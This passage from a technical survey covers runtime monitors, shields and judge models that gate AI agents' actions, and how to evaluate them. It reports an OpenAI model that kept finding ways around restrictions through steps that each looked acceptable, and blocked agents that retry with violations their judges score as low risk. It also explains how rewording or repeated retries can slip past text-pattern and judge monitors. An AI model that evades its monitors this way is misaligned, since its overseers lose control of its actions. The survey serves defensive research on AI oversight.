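The assistant's logic monitor can also fail in a less obvious way, by losing its totals in a crash. If it restarts with them all at zero, everyone who has already received 500 dollars today can receive another 500. The monitor must therefore store its totals somewhere that survives a crash. If it records a transfer before the money is sent, a crash between the two steps leaves the total too high, and the gate may later block a permitted payment. If it records the transfer afterwards, a crash can leave the total too low, and the gate may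 allow payments that exceed the cap.

### Protecting the monitor

A proof about a monitor applies only as long as nothing alters the monitor. De Niz warns that a bug or an attack in the unverified part of a system can corrupt the enforcer that is supposed to control it. The unverified part may also be able to delay verified software, so that a correct command comes too late.

De Niz's design runs the ordinary controller inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory. The enforcer runs outside it, in a hypervisor, a small verified program that controls the hardware, so the controller can't write to the enforcer's memory or stop its timer. This separation also reduces the amount of software that needs to be verified, because a fault in the controller can't spread to the parts that keep the drone safe.

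Qin and colleagues apply a similar separation to robots directed by language models. They put the rules, the monitor and the recovery procedures in a separate layer that every action must pass through, so an operator can change a rule without modifying the agent.

For the example assistant, the most important protection is control of the passwords. If the assistant knows the password to the bank account, it can bypass the gate and pay someone without any checks. The gate should hold the password instead, and use it only for transfers it has approved. The assistant also shouldn't be able to edit the approved list, the stored totals or the log.

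### Monitoring sequences of actions

A gate that examines each action separately misses some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company learned this during limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some cases, each step looked acceptable and only the sequence showed that the model was getting past a control. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused internal access to the model.

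Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and may let it continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what it was doing.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-block rate. It also notes that the model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour in the replay, so some situations may have turned out better by chance. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

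Logic monitors and learned evaluators both read the whole trace. A learned evaluator can sometimes recognise a suspicious sequence that nobody foresaw, which a logic monitor can't do. The two work well together because, when someone finds a new way around a control, the system's designers can often write a rule against that sequence and leave the evaluator to look for others.

### Asking a person

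OpenAI's monitor lets the user make the final decision. Many systems also defer to a person when a verdict is uncertain. Ray's results cover human review only if the reviewer always returns a safe decision, so they don't apply to reviewers who make mistakes.

The effect of a fallible reviewer can be worked out from the earlier example of 1,000 emails, in which an evaluator flagged 18 of the 20 that contained personal data and 49 of the 980 that didn't. Suppose a reviewer looks at all 67 flagged emails, wrongly approves 20% of the real violations and wrongly refuses 10% of the harmless emails:

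| | Evaluator alone | Evaluator and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed (of 20) | 2 | 5.6 |
| Harmless emails blocked (of 980) | 49 | 4.9 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 28% |
| False-block rate | 5% | 0.5% |

The reviewer removes nine in ten false blocks but nearly triples the miss rate, because an email now stays blocked only if both the evaluator and the reviewer reject it. To bring the miss rate back down to its earlier level, the operator has to lower the evaluator's threshold, which gives the reviewer more to read. Even at the current threshold, nearly three in four flagged emails are harmless, and a reviewer who approves most of what they see may stop reading closely.

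A reviewer's mistakes matter less if their approval can't override every check. In the assistant's case, a person can sensibly overrule the judge on whether a sentence identifies a tenant. The daily cap requires no such judgement, so the gate can still enforce it whatever the reviewer decides.

People are also slow to answer. An email can wait until morning, but a drone has to do something while it waits for an answer, and its battery limits how long it can hover. Its designers have to set a deadline for the answer and choose what the drone will do if nobody replies, such as landing in the nearest open field.

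## What changes when the AI system reacts to being blocked?

Much of the evidence on monitors comes from recorded runs. Chennabasappa and colleagues scored LlamaFirewall on recordings, and Xiao and colleagues did the same for ContrAgent on AgentDojo. A recording shows which actions a monitor would have flagged, but the recorded agent continues as though it had not been blocked. A live agent whose email is blocked may give up, reword the email or try another tool. The monitor then has to judge proposed actions that are not in the recording, so the running system may be safer or less safe than the recording suggests.

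### Two agents that look the same until a block

Ray uses an example to prove that more recordings can't close this gap. Agents A and B each take two steps. The first step is a violation with probability $q$, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the gate allows the first step, the second is always harmless, so recordings made without a gate look the same for both agents. After a block, agent A proposes a harmless second step, but agent B proposes a new violation with probability $p$.

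Suppose $q$ is 20%, $p$ is 50%, and the operator will accept no violations at all. The scores are no help, so the gate has to block the first step of either agent. It can then allow A's second step but must also block B's. The expected number of compliant proposals it blocks per run is

$\text{A: } 1-q = 0.8, \qquad \text{B: } (1-q)+(1-p) = 1.3$

An operator who has only ungated recordings and judge scores can't tell which of these costs to expect.

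### Taking future steps into account

A gate should therefore consider what a block leads to. In Ray's rule, the gate takes the expected harm that a block prevents now and subtracts the expected cost of stopping a compliant action. It blocks if the result is at least as large as the extra future cost that the block brings:

$\lambda p_t - w_t(1-p_t) \ge \Gamma_t$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the current proposal is a violation, given the gate's observations so far. A violation costs $\lambda$, and blocking a compliant action costs $w_t$. The continuation gap $\Gamma_t$ is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the action.

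Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to a violation and 1 to a false block. If a block has no effect on later losses, the gate should block any proposal with at least a 9% chance of being a violation. If the agent tends to respond to a block with something worse, adding 1.5 to future loss, this cut-off rises to 23%. If a block usually ends an attack, reducing future loss by 0.5, the cut-off falls to about 5%.

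To calculate the gap, the operator needs a model of how the agent responds to blocks. Ray calculates it for a small invented model. The agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score otherwise. High-scoring first proposals are violations 80% of the time, compared with 20% for low-scoring ones. Allowing the first proposal ends the run, while blocking it leads the agent to make a second, which always gets the low score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one scored high and 2% of the time if it scored low.

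Ray then calculates the lowest cost at which at most 5% of runs contain a violation:

| What the gate can use | Compliant proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|
| Everything it has seen so far | 0.551 |
| The current score and the step number | 0.863 |
| A fixed threshold on the score | 1.137 |

A gate with full memory can block a second proposal only if the first scored high. Without that memory, it has to treat all second proposals alike, although some are 98% likely to be harmless. If its threshold is also fixed, it can't distinguish a second proposal from a low-scoring first one.

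In the same model, testing a gate on recorded runs makes it look safer than it is. Without a gate, 44% of runs contain a violation. On recordings of these runs, a gate that blocks only high scores would catch nearly three quarters of the violations, which suggests that 12% of runs would remain unsafe. When the gate is in operation, 36% are unsafe, because many blocked agents try again with a violation that gets a low score.

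However, remembering blocked attempts can cause problems for a logic monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) considers a monitor that reads attempted actions and checks that the agent never makes an unapproved request. After one unapproved attempt, the monitor correctly reports a permanent violation, even if the gate blocked the request. A gate that blocks whenever the monitor reports a violation will then block every later request. Resetting the monitor after each block doesn't solve this, because it can erase approvals and revocations that later decisions need. A system can instead keep one record of actions that took effect, for checking such rules, and another of all attempts, for the judge and the audit log.

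### Ray's reruns with a live gate

Ray also ran AgentDojo's planted-instruction attacks with a judge screening each tool call at the gate. The agent was a model with 7 billion parameters, and Ray carried out 949 runs in each condition:

| Gate | Calls stopped | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
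| Judge with 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The heavier gate's effect on attacks is far too large to be due to chance. The lighter gate had no significant effect overall ($p = 0.09$). It did reduce successful attacks on the Slack messaging tasks from 25 to 11 of 105, but the share of tasks completed there also fell, from 22% to 12%.

The heavier gate did the most unnecessary harm on the office tasks. No attack succeeded in any of the 560 office runs even without a gate, but the heavier gate still stopped 85% of the calls and reduced task completion from 26% to 16%.

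A judge's ability to rank recorded instructions was a poor guide to its effect in these runs. On AgentDojo's banking instructions, Gemma 2 had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for the judge with 3 billion parameters. As a live gate, Gemma 2 reduced successful banking attacks only from 12 to 9 of 144, even at the strictest of the three thresholds that Ray tried, while the smaller judge reduced them to zero. The main reason is probably that the smaller judge stopped 91% of banking calls and Gemma 2 stopped 35%, a difference that AUC doesn't measure.

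Some attacks succeeded only when the gate was present. Ray repeated 389 of the runs and compared the outcomes task by task. For the heavier gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that a block can send the agent down a different path where another attack works.

That is plausible, but some of these attacks may reflect ordinary variation between runs. In the main test, the lighter gate stopped no travel calls, yet successful attacks on travel tasks rose from 8 to 9 and completed tasks fell from 15 to 13. Comparing repeated ungated runs with each other would show how many of the 22 attacks to attribute to the gate.

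### Why clear refusals can help

In the Carnegie Mellon study, by contrast, rule checks never reduced task completion. Hong and colleagues suggest that a block returns a useful error message and also keeps the agent from finishing with a wrong result.

Their setting differs from Ray's in several ways. The rule checks stop only calls that break a stated requirement, whereas Ray's heavier gate stopped most calls, many of them harmless. An agent can often fix a call that fails a rule check, for example by supplying the right customer's ID, but it has nothing to fix in a harmless call that a judge has wrongly flagged. Ray's agent also still had the attacker's instruction in its context after a block, and it was a much weaker model than GPT-5.

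*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests how the content of the denial message affects the AI system. The team wrote rule checks in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and ran five Qwen models on $\tau^2$-bench's customer-service tasks. They compared a bare denial, which states only that the call did not run, with a fuller message that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

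| | No checks | Bare denial | Denial with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The loss with bare denials is statistically significant, so even exact rules can reduce task completion. When denials include reasons, the remaining loss could be due to chance, but so could the improvement over bare denials ($p = 0.13$). There is stronger evidence that reasons help agents meet a missing requirement and then carry out the action ($p = 0.02$). Reasons also seem to reduce pointless repetition. A 2-billion-parameter model tried each denied action about 1.9 times without reasons and 1.4 times with them.

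The largest model completed 71.2% of tasks when denials came with reasons and 75.9% when they didn't. The reasons can't explain most of this difference. The model solved 43 tasks only in the runs without reasons, and on 35 of those tasks it had no calls denied in the runs with reasons, so it never saw a reason.

Explaining a denial also helps little when the agent has no permitted way to finish the task. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it. The agents completed 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%, although every denial came with a reason. On telecom tasks, which rarely require changing data, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

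### What the agent should receive after a block

The argument for not telling an agent why its call was blocked is that it could use the reason to get around the gate. In the system *KAIJU* (2026) describes, a language model plans all its tool calls before the gate checks them, and a blocked call returns only a generic error. If the agent learned that a text pattern had caught its delete command, it could write the same deletion in a way that doesn't match the pattern.

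This danger depends on what the monitor checks. Text patterns and judges rely on an action's wording to detect harm, and the agent can change the wording. The example assistant's transfer cap checks the total itself, so knowing the cap is 500 dollars doesn't help the assistant pay Maria 550. For rules like this, withholding the reason for a block gains little and makes honest mistakes harder to correct.

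An agent can keep guessing even if the gate returns only a generic error. If a judge misses 10% of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of the same violation has a 27% chance of getting at least one through. With ten versions, the chance is 65%. The gate therefore needs a limit on retries, whatever message it sends. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, gives the reason for each block and allows at most two retries.

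Some agents ignore even a clear refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions they could not answer from the available material, along with a search tool that refused and explained why. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 84% of these questions on average, up from 24% with an ordinary search tool. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for those two, raising the rate to 17%. A gate can stop a tool call even if the agent doesn't accept the refusal, but it can't make the agent choose a sensible next step.

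A monitor's verdict can make clear whether the agent should revise its plan or stop. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guard gives one verdict for plans the agent should revise and another for requests it should decline. An agent that receives the second verdict has no reason to keep looking for an acceptable plan.

With substitution, the agent doesn't have to find a correction itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a small change to a denied call and proves that the rules permit the result. If an account has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the program can reduce the 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It found a permitted change for 88 of the 252 denials caused by the values in a call, usually in about 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect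 on task completion is unknown.

A permitted action may also differ from what the user wants. In 18 of the 88 cases, the program charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate, and some customers might rather keep their old flight. The system's designer has to specify which changes preserve the user's intention. The agent also has to be told about the substitution, or it will plan its next steps from a false record. Similarly, a shielded agent learns something false when training software credits the wrong action.

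When a good substitute exists, replacing an action instead of blocking it can greatly reduce the loss from false alarms. If a false block has a loss of 1 and a safe substitute has a loss of at most $\ell$, Ray shows that substitution reduces the expected loss per compliant action from the false-block rate $\alpha$ to at most $\ell\alpha$. With $\ell = 0.2$, a gate that wrongly replaces 5% of compliant actions has an expected loss no greater than one that blocks 1% of them.

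Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before every command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a block redirects Claude to another approach, and that the system escalates to the user with a permission prompt only if Claude keeps proposing blocked actions. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks.

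Asking a person to review only after the agent has failed several times means fewer questions for the user, but the reviewer needs to know about the failures. The guards in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) block a call permanently once the agent runs out of retries, and send a person the complete history, including earlier feedback. A reviewer who saw only the fourth version of an email could easily approve it without knowing what the first three contained.

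### What an evaluation must report

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting on these monitors. An evaluation should give the operating point (the target miss rate and false-block rate), not only an AUC. It should also describe the policy language, the attacks that any guarantee covers, and the facts the gate takes as given, such as the date from a trusted clock.

Ray also asks whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it. In light of *LEANGUARD*, it makes sense to also report the exact message the agent receives and the limit on retries. Results for a gate with one message may not hold for the same gate with a different message.

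Recorded scores are useful for choosing candidates, but the evaluation also needs runs of the same tasks with and without the gate operating. It should separately report successful attacks, completed tasks and the share of calls stopped. If it reported only successful attacks, Ray's heavier gate would look like a clear success.

An evaluation should state where the calibration examples came from and why new violations are expected to resemble them. Violations recorded without a gate don't include attempts made after a block, such as an email that the agent words more carefully because its last one was blocked. An operator can instead collect examples with the gate running. But if the operator changes the threshold based on those examples, the gate will block different actions and the agent may respond differently, so the new threshold needs its own live test.

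## How far must interpretability, enforcement and adaptability be traded against each other?

Ramnauth and colleagues write that designers often have to choose between a guardrail that covers a broad range of behaviour but enforces its limits weakly and one that enforces them strongly within a narrow scope. Interpretability and adaptability complicate this choice.

Interpretability here means that a person can predict a monitor's verdict and check it afterwards. Enforcement describes whether the monitor rules out violations or only makes them rarer, and under which assumptions. Adaptability is how quickly and safely the monitor can adjust to a new policy, a new threat or a changed environment.

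| Monitor | Interpretability | Enforcement | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier or probe | A score without reasons | Violations become rarer; a calibrated bound needs new cases to resemble old ones | New labels and retraining |
| Judge that reads a policy | Written reasons, which may not explain the verdict | Same as a classifier | New text applies at once, with unknown accuracy |
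| Logic monitor | Anyone can replay a verdict | No violations of the formula, if the predicates are right | Someone must write and check each new rule |
| Shield | Each refusal follows from a model, but may look many steps ahead | No violations from inside the winning region, if the model is right | New model, then recomputation |

Until recently, there was little evidence for the clear advantage in interpretability that logic monitors seem to have. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable. None had anyone other than its authors interpret the formulas it produced.

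### How well do people read formulas?

Siu and colleagues tested whether 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods well, could interpret rules written in signal temporal logic. Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a rule for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether the rule was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win), impossible to satisfy, or loose enough to let blue lose.

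On average, participants got 45% of the answers right. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", and they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed a loss. This is the worst kind of error in a safety review, because the reviewer approves a rule that permits what it should prevent.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with participants' scores (0.28), and the 13 experts were equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues also presented the rules as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but neither format significantly improved their accuracy. Reviewers who use ContrAgent, which translates its formulas back into English for them, may therefore catch fewer mistakes than its designers hope.

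The game was a hard test, since participants had to consider every possible plan. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested simpler skills in linear temporal logic. They collected questions from a class of 90 students, then gave a selection to 57 students from the next year's class, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their thinking aloud. These are the error rates:

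| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row includes only answers in which the researchers identified a misconception, so the true error rates may be slightly higher. Even so, checking a single trace was clearly the easiest task. A person who doubts a logic monitor's verdict can usually check it by replaying the trace, but writing the rule is much more error-prone.

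The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", written $G$. For example, the correct formula for the policy that the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes access is $G(\text{revoked} \rightarrow \neg\text{send})$. Without the $G$, the rule applies only to the first step of the session, when the user has not revoked anything yet, so the monitor would report the rule as permanently satisfied and never block a message.

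Many participants also forgot that "until" requires the second event to happen, the same requirement that made the first version of the refund rule too strict. Nine of the 11 students who thought aloud made this mistake when translating formulas into English.

Example traces may help more than translations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool in which a user writes a formula, uses examples to inspect its meaning, and revises it. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful for their own formulas. Siu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing reviewers example runs or asking them which of several rules is right instead of whether one rule is. For the refund rule, a single run in which a customer only asks about opening hours is enough to expose the faulty first version.

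### Can anyone check a shield's refusal?

A shield's refusals are harder to understand because the harm may be many moves away. When the shield blocks "east" at 1A in the drone example, the explanation can still be short. After that move, three gusts in a row could carry the drone into the building, whichever way it steers.

The explanation is short because a gust has the same effect whatever direction the drone chooses. If the worst response depended on the drone's choice, the explanation would have to cover each choice separately. With two choices at every step, a danger 20 steps away could require about a million branches. Probabilistic shields have a different problem. At 4A the shield can report a 14% crash risk against a limit of 5%, but in a realistic model such a figure is a sum over an enormous number of possible flights.

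A worst-case shield is easier to check than to understand. If the algorithm saves the round in which it marked each cell, a small independent program can check the whole table by looking one move ahead from each cell. People still have to judge whether the model of the wind is right.

After an accident, investigators may also want to understand the agent that the shield was guarding. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of how intentional an agent's recorded behaviour was, to help decide who is responsible for unintended harm.

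### Are a judge's stated reasons the real ones?

A judge model can give its reasons in plain English, but those reasons may have little to do with the verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that label content according to a policy in their input. It warns that their written reasoning can contain made-up content, including wording that doesn't reflect that policy.

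In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether a judge model's verdict depends on the rules it is given. They took conversations that broke a rule on a list, deleted that rule, and ran the judge again. The conversations then broke none of the remaining rules, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". It did in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% when the model reasoned in writing first. It did in only 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies.

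DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74% when the researchers reordered the rules, which should make no difference. If a judge still flags a message after the relevant rule is removed, an explanation that cites that rule is of little use. An operator can test any judge by reordering or removing rules, without access to its internals.

Written reasoning also takes time. Li and colleagues trained a judge that replaces most of it with ten internal states that never become text. The judge ran about 11 times as fast as a version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning, and averaged 84.5% accuracy on their main benchmarks. Its output still names the broken rule, but a reviewer can't read the steps behind that decision. This makes the judge less interpretable, though the loss is smaller if the written steps were unreliable anyway.

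When a rule uses a learned predicate, only part of the explanation for its verdict is dependable. Marra and colleagues point out that a person can trace exactly how the predicates' values led to the verdict, but this doesn't explain how the neural network arrived at those values. For example, the log for a blocked email can show that the recipient was unapproved and that the judge detected personal data, but not why the judge detected it.

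### Following a new policy

A judge that reads its policy from the input can apply a new version to the next message. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI's internal tool Safety Reasoner lets the company update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches new models under strict policies, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this kind of model for nuanced subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where good explanations matter more than speed.

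A model that can read a policy may still misapply it. In one internal test, OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46%, Safety Reasoner 52% and GPT-5 43%. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 47%. Still, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

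A high score on a fixed policy also says little about whether a judge would respond to a change. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested this directly with 265 images and 28 policies. A medical-education site might allow an image containing nudity that a family site must block, and nearly every image in the test was acceptable under some policies and unacceptable under others. Their Policy Shift Score credits a model only for handling these changes correctly on the same image:

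| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52% | 51% | 1.6 | 0.3 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 78% | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 86% | 70% | 72.1 | 0.2 s |

"Familiar" policies are ones from the families used to train PolicyShiftGuard. Llama Guard 4 barely responded to the policy at all. Song and colleagues trained their own model on pairs of prompts with the same image, where one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. Part of the training error is

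$\max\bigl(0,\; m - (s_{\text{block}} - s_{\text{allow}})\bigr)$

where $s_{\text{block}}$ and $s_{\text{allow}}$ are the model's "unsafe" scores under the two policies and $m$ is a margin. The error is zero only if the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least $m$. Recognising a worrying image isn't enough, because the image is identical in both prompts.

This training worked well for familiar policies, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on new ones, where Gemini was more accurate. A judge can therefore be fast and accurate on the policies its makers anticipated but do poorly on one an operator writes later. Written reasoning may help a little. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that guard models that reason beat those that don't by 3 to 4% on benchmarks with custom policies.

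A guard may need different changes to handle a new threat than to handle a new policy. If attackers learn to disguise personal data, rewriting the definition of personal data may not help, but retraining the guard on disguised examples might. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) automates this retraining. An attacker model generates cases, a labeller marks them, and the guard trains on the results for ten rounds. The experiment compares two runs that start from the same guard and archive of attack strategies, but only one run adds new strategies. This separates the benefit of new strategies from the benefit of more examples.

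### Rules that a language model writes

Rules are slow to change mainly because people have to write them. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the rules and then try to prove them correct:

1. The model turns a request, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company, into a Python function. It also writes a list of constraints that the function must meet.
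2. The system identifies ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself.
3. It generates test cases and revises the function until it passes them.
4. A program verifier tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and tries again.

VeriGuard's finished function checks each action before it takes effect. On a benchmark of attacks against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced successful attacks from 52% to zero and raised task completion from 42% to 63%. A judge model with the same information also stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 40% of its tasks.

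Much of this difference may come from the feedback rather than the verified rules. When VeriGuard halted forbidden tool calls without telling the agent why, completion was only 45%. The results also don't show how much the proofs contribute. Successful attacks had already fallen to zero before Miculicich and colleagues added the verification step, so verification could help only in cases that this benchmark doesn't contain.

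The proof also shows only that the function agrees with the constraints. The same language model can write both, so a single misreading may affect both. If neither covers the "cc" field of an email, the verifier will confirm that they agree, and the agent can still copy in an outsider. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sound only if the user checks that the constraints reflect what the user wants. Most participants in Siu and colleagues' study did badly at a similar task.

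Another weak point is the language model that extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text during operation. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text identifies one recipient by email address and the other only as "Dona Jhonson". The expected output lists the second recipient as dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the text. If example.com is the company's domain, a proven-correct function would approve the email without checking its actual destination. Reading the address from the structured tool call would avoid this problem wherever such a call exists.

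Hong and colleagues argue that a system can't guarantee anything if a language model writes or runs its rules. This seems right when the model runs the rules, because each new input can produce a new error. But it seems too strong when the model only writes them, because a generated rule is ordinary code once a competent person has checked it.

### When the environment changes

A shield adapts to a changed environment only when its model is updated. Suppose the chance of a gust rises from 5% to 15% in autumn. The lowest possible crash risk from cell 3A then rises from 0.7% to about 6%, above the shield's 5% limit. A shield that still uses the old gust probability would continue to treat 3A as acceptable.

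An adaptive shield would estimate the chance of a gust from recent flights and recompute its table. Recomputing the table for a small grid takes almost no time, but collecting enough data takes longer. If the drone meets 5 gusts in 100 moves, the true rate could be as high as about 10% (with 95% confidence). A careful designer would use 10%, which gives a risk of 2.8% at 3A and 27% at 4A. The shield would be stricter than necessary at first and could become less strict as the estimate improved.

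A worst-case shield ignores how often gusts occur, so it needs an update only when they become stronger than its model allows. Past flights are a poor guide to when an update is needed, because the first gust that exceeds the model may cause a crash.

Designers can also build some tolerance into a shield beforehand. Cano Córdoba extends worst-case shields to handle observations that arrive late, and tests them in a driving simulator. A shield that receives a car's position late has to allow for everywhere the car could be now, so longer delays tend to leave fewer permitted actions.

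### What to test again after a change

A change that takes a minute to make can invalidate months of testing. What an operator has to test again depends on what changed:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New policy text for a judge | Both error rates and the threshold, on cases labelled under the new text; the effect of deleting or reordering rules |
| Retrained classifier | Old attacks as well as new ones; the threshold |
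| New version of the monitored model | Any probe, because it reads the old model's activations; how the new model reacts to blocks |
| Edited rule | Example traces that should pass or fail; conflicts with other rules |
| New model behind a learned predicate | The threshold in every rule that uses the predicate |
| New environment model for a shield | The model's fit to recorded data; whether the system is inside the new winning region |

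Adapting a judge to a new policy mainly takes labelling work, because conformal calibration needs at least 19 labelled violations of that policy for a target miss rate of 5%, and at least 99 for 1%.

Changing a rule partway through a trace can cause trouble. Suppose the operator lowers the assistant's daily transfer cap from 500 dollars to 300 at noon, when Maria has already received 450. The gate can refuse further transfers, but today's total exceeds the new cap, so the operator has to decide whether the morning's transfers count. A new rule may also depend on events that nobody recorded. For example, a ban on outside messages after the agent has read personal data can't take into account files it read this morning unless the system recorded that it read them.

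### Rules first, judges first, or both?

Hong and colleagues argue for starting with rules. An individual may accept some risk from a personal assistant, but a company can suffer severe damage from a single leaked patient database. For such a company, making certain actions impossible, even under attack, matters more than how an agent usually behaves. They mention an airline agent that could cancel a flight the customer had already taken, because the rule against this was only in its prompt, whereas a check in the software would have prevented it.

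One objection to relying on exact rules is that about a quarter of the requirements in Hong and colleagues' sample can't be written as exact rules. A weaker objection is that a rule excludes only what its formula describes, and people often write the wrong formula. This is a serious problem for complicated temporal rules, but much less so for the airline's check, which only compares a date with today's. Most of the enforceable requirements in the sample need checks about as simple as the airline's, and neither human study tested rules of that kind.

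Ramnauth and colleagues work in settings where that share is probably much higher. A system for anxious patients in a waiting room must be empathetic and avoid escalating conflict, but the same sentence can calm one person and upset another. A conversation can also drift towards bad advice without any single reply breaking a rule. Their system uses a second model to compare each proposed reply with written constraints, and can then filter the reply, regenerate it or redirect the conversation. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalation in schools. An operator can change the constraints without retraining the main model.

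A judge can't guarantee that a behavior will never occur, and Ramnauth and colleagues don't claim formal guarantees. But nobody knows how to write an exact rule for empathy, so in these settings the realistic alternative to a judge is often no monitor at all. Some of what such a system does can still be checked exactly. If a therapy robot may contact only a child's parents, an exact check on the recipient is better than a judge.

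Others would combine the approaches from the start. Lukina (2024), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, argues that learning methods can recover performance lost when the environment changes but leave the system open to safety violations, while formal methods rarely prioritize performance. Marra and colleagues add that when the predicates are visible, a person can find the one with the wrong value and correct it. The main weakness, as in their example of pedestrians and red lights, is that a predicate may not mean what the rule's author intended.

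For the example assistant, a mixture of monitors removes one trade-off, because the operator doesn't have to choose a single level of enforcement for all three policies. The transfer cap stays exact even when the operator rewrites the definition of personal data.

Another difficulty remains but moves from writing rules to grounding their predicates, which means defining them, labelling examples and measuring errors. The rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is short and easy to read because the hard part, defining "personal data", is done outside the formula. If the operator adds medical details to the definition, the gate starts to block different emails, but the formula stays the same, so a reviewer who reads only the formula wouldn't notice the change.

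Accepting weaker enforcement in return for interpretability can still be worthwhile. A property manager can judge whether an email contains personal data without knowing any logic, whereas students who had taken lectures on temporal logic got nearly half of their formulas wrong. Enforcement is weaker because labelled examples can only bound the learned judge's error rate.

A mixture also still requires a trade-off between changing a policy quickly and having evidence that the new version works, because every new policy starts without test cases of its own. OpenAI reduces the risk by launching with a strict version and relaxing it later, but this blocks more harmless content in the meantime.

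Song and colleagues built their benchmark with a method that could help operators get test cases faster. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and the researchers took the majority answer. Ordinary code then applied each policy to those facts to label the images. An operator with such a record can relabel thousands of old cases as soon as a policy changes, provided the record covers everything the new policy mentions. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with those labels about 89% of the time, so an operator would still need to check some by hand.
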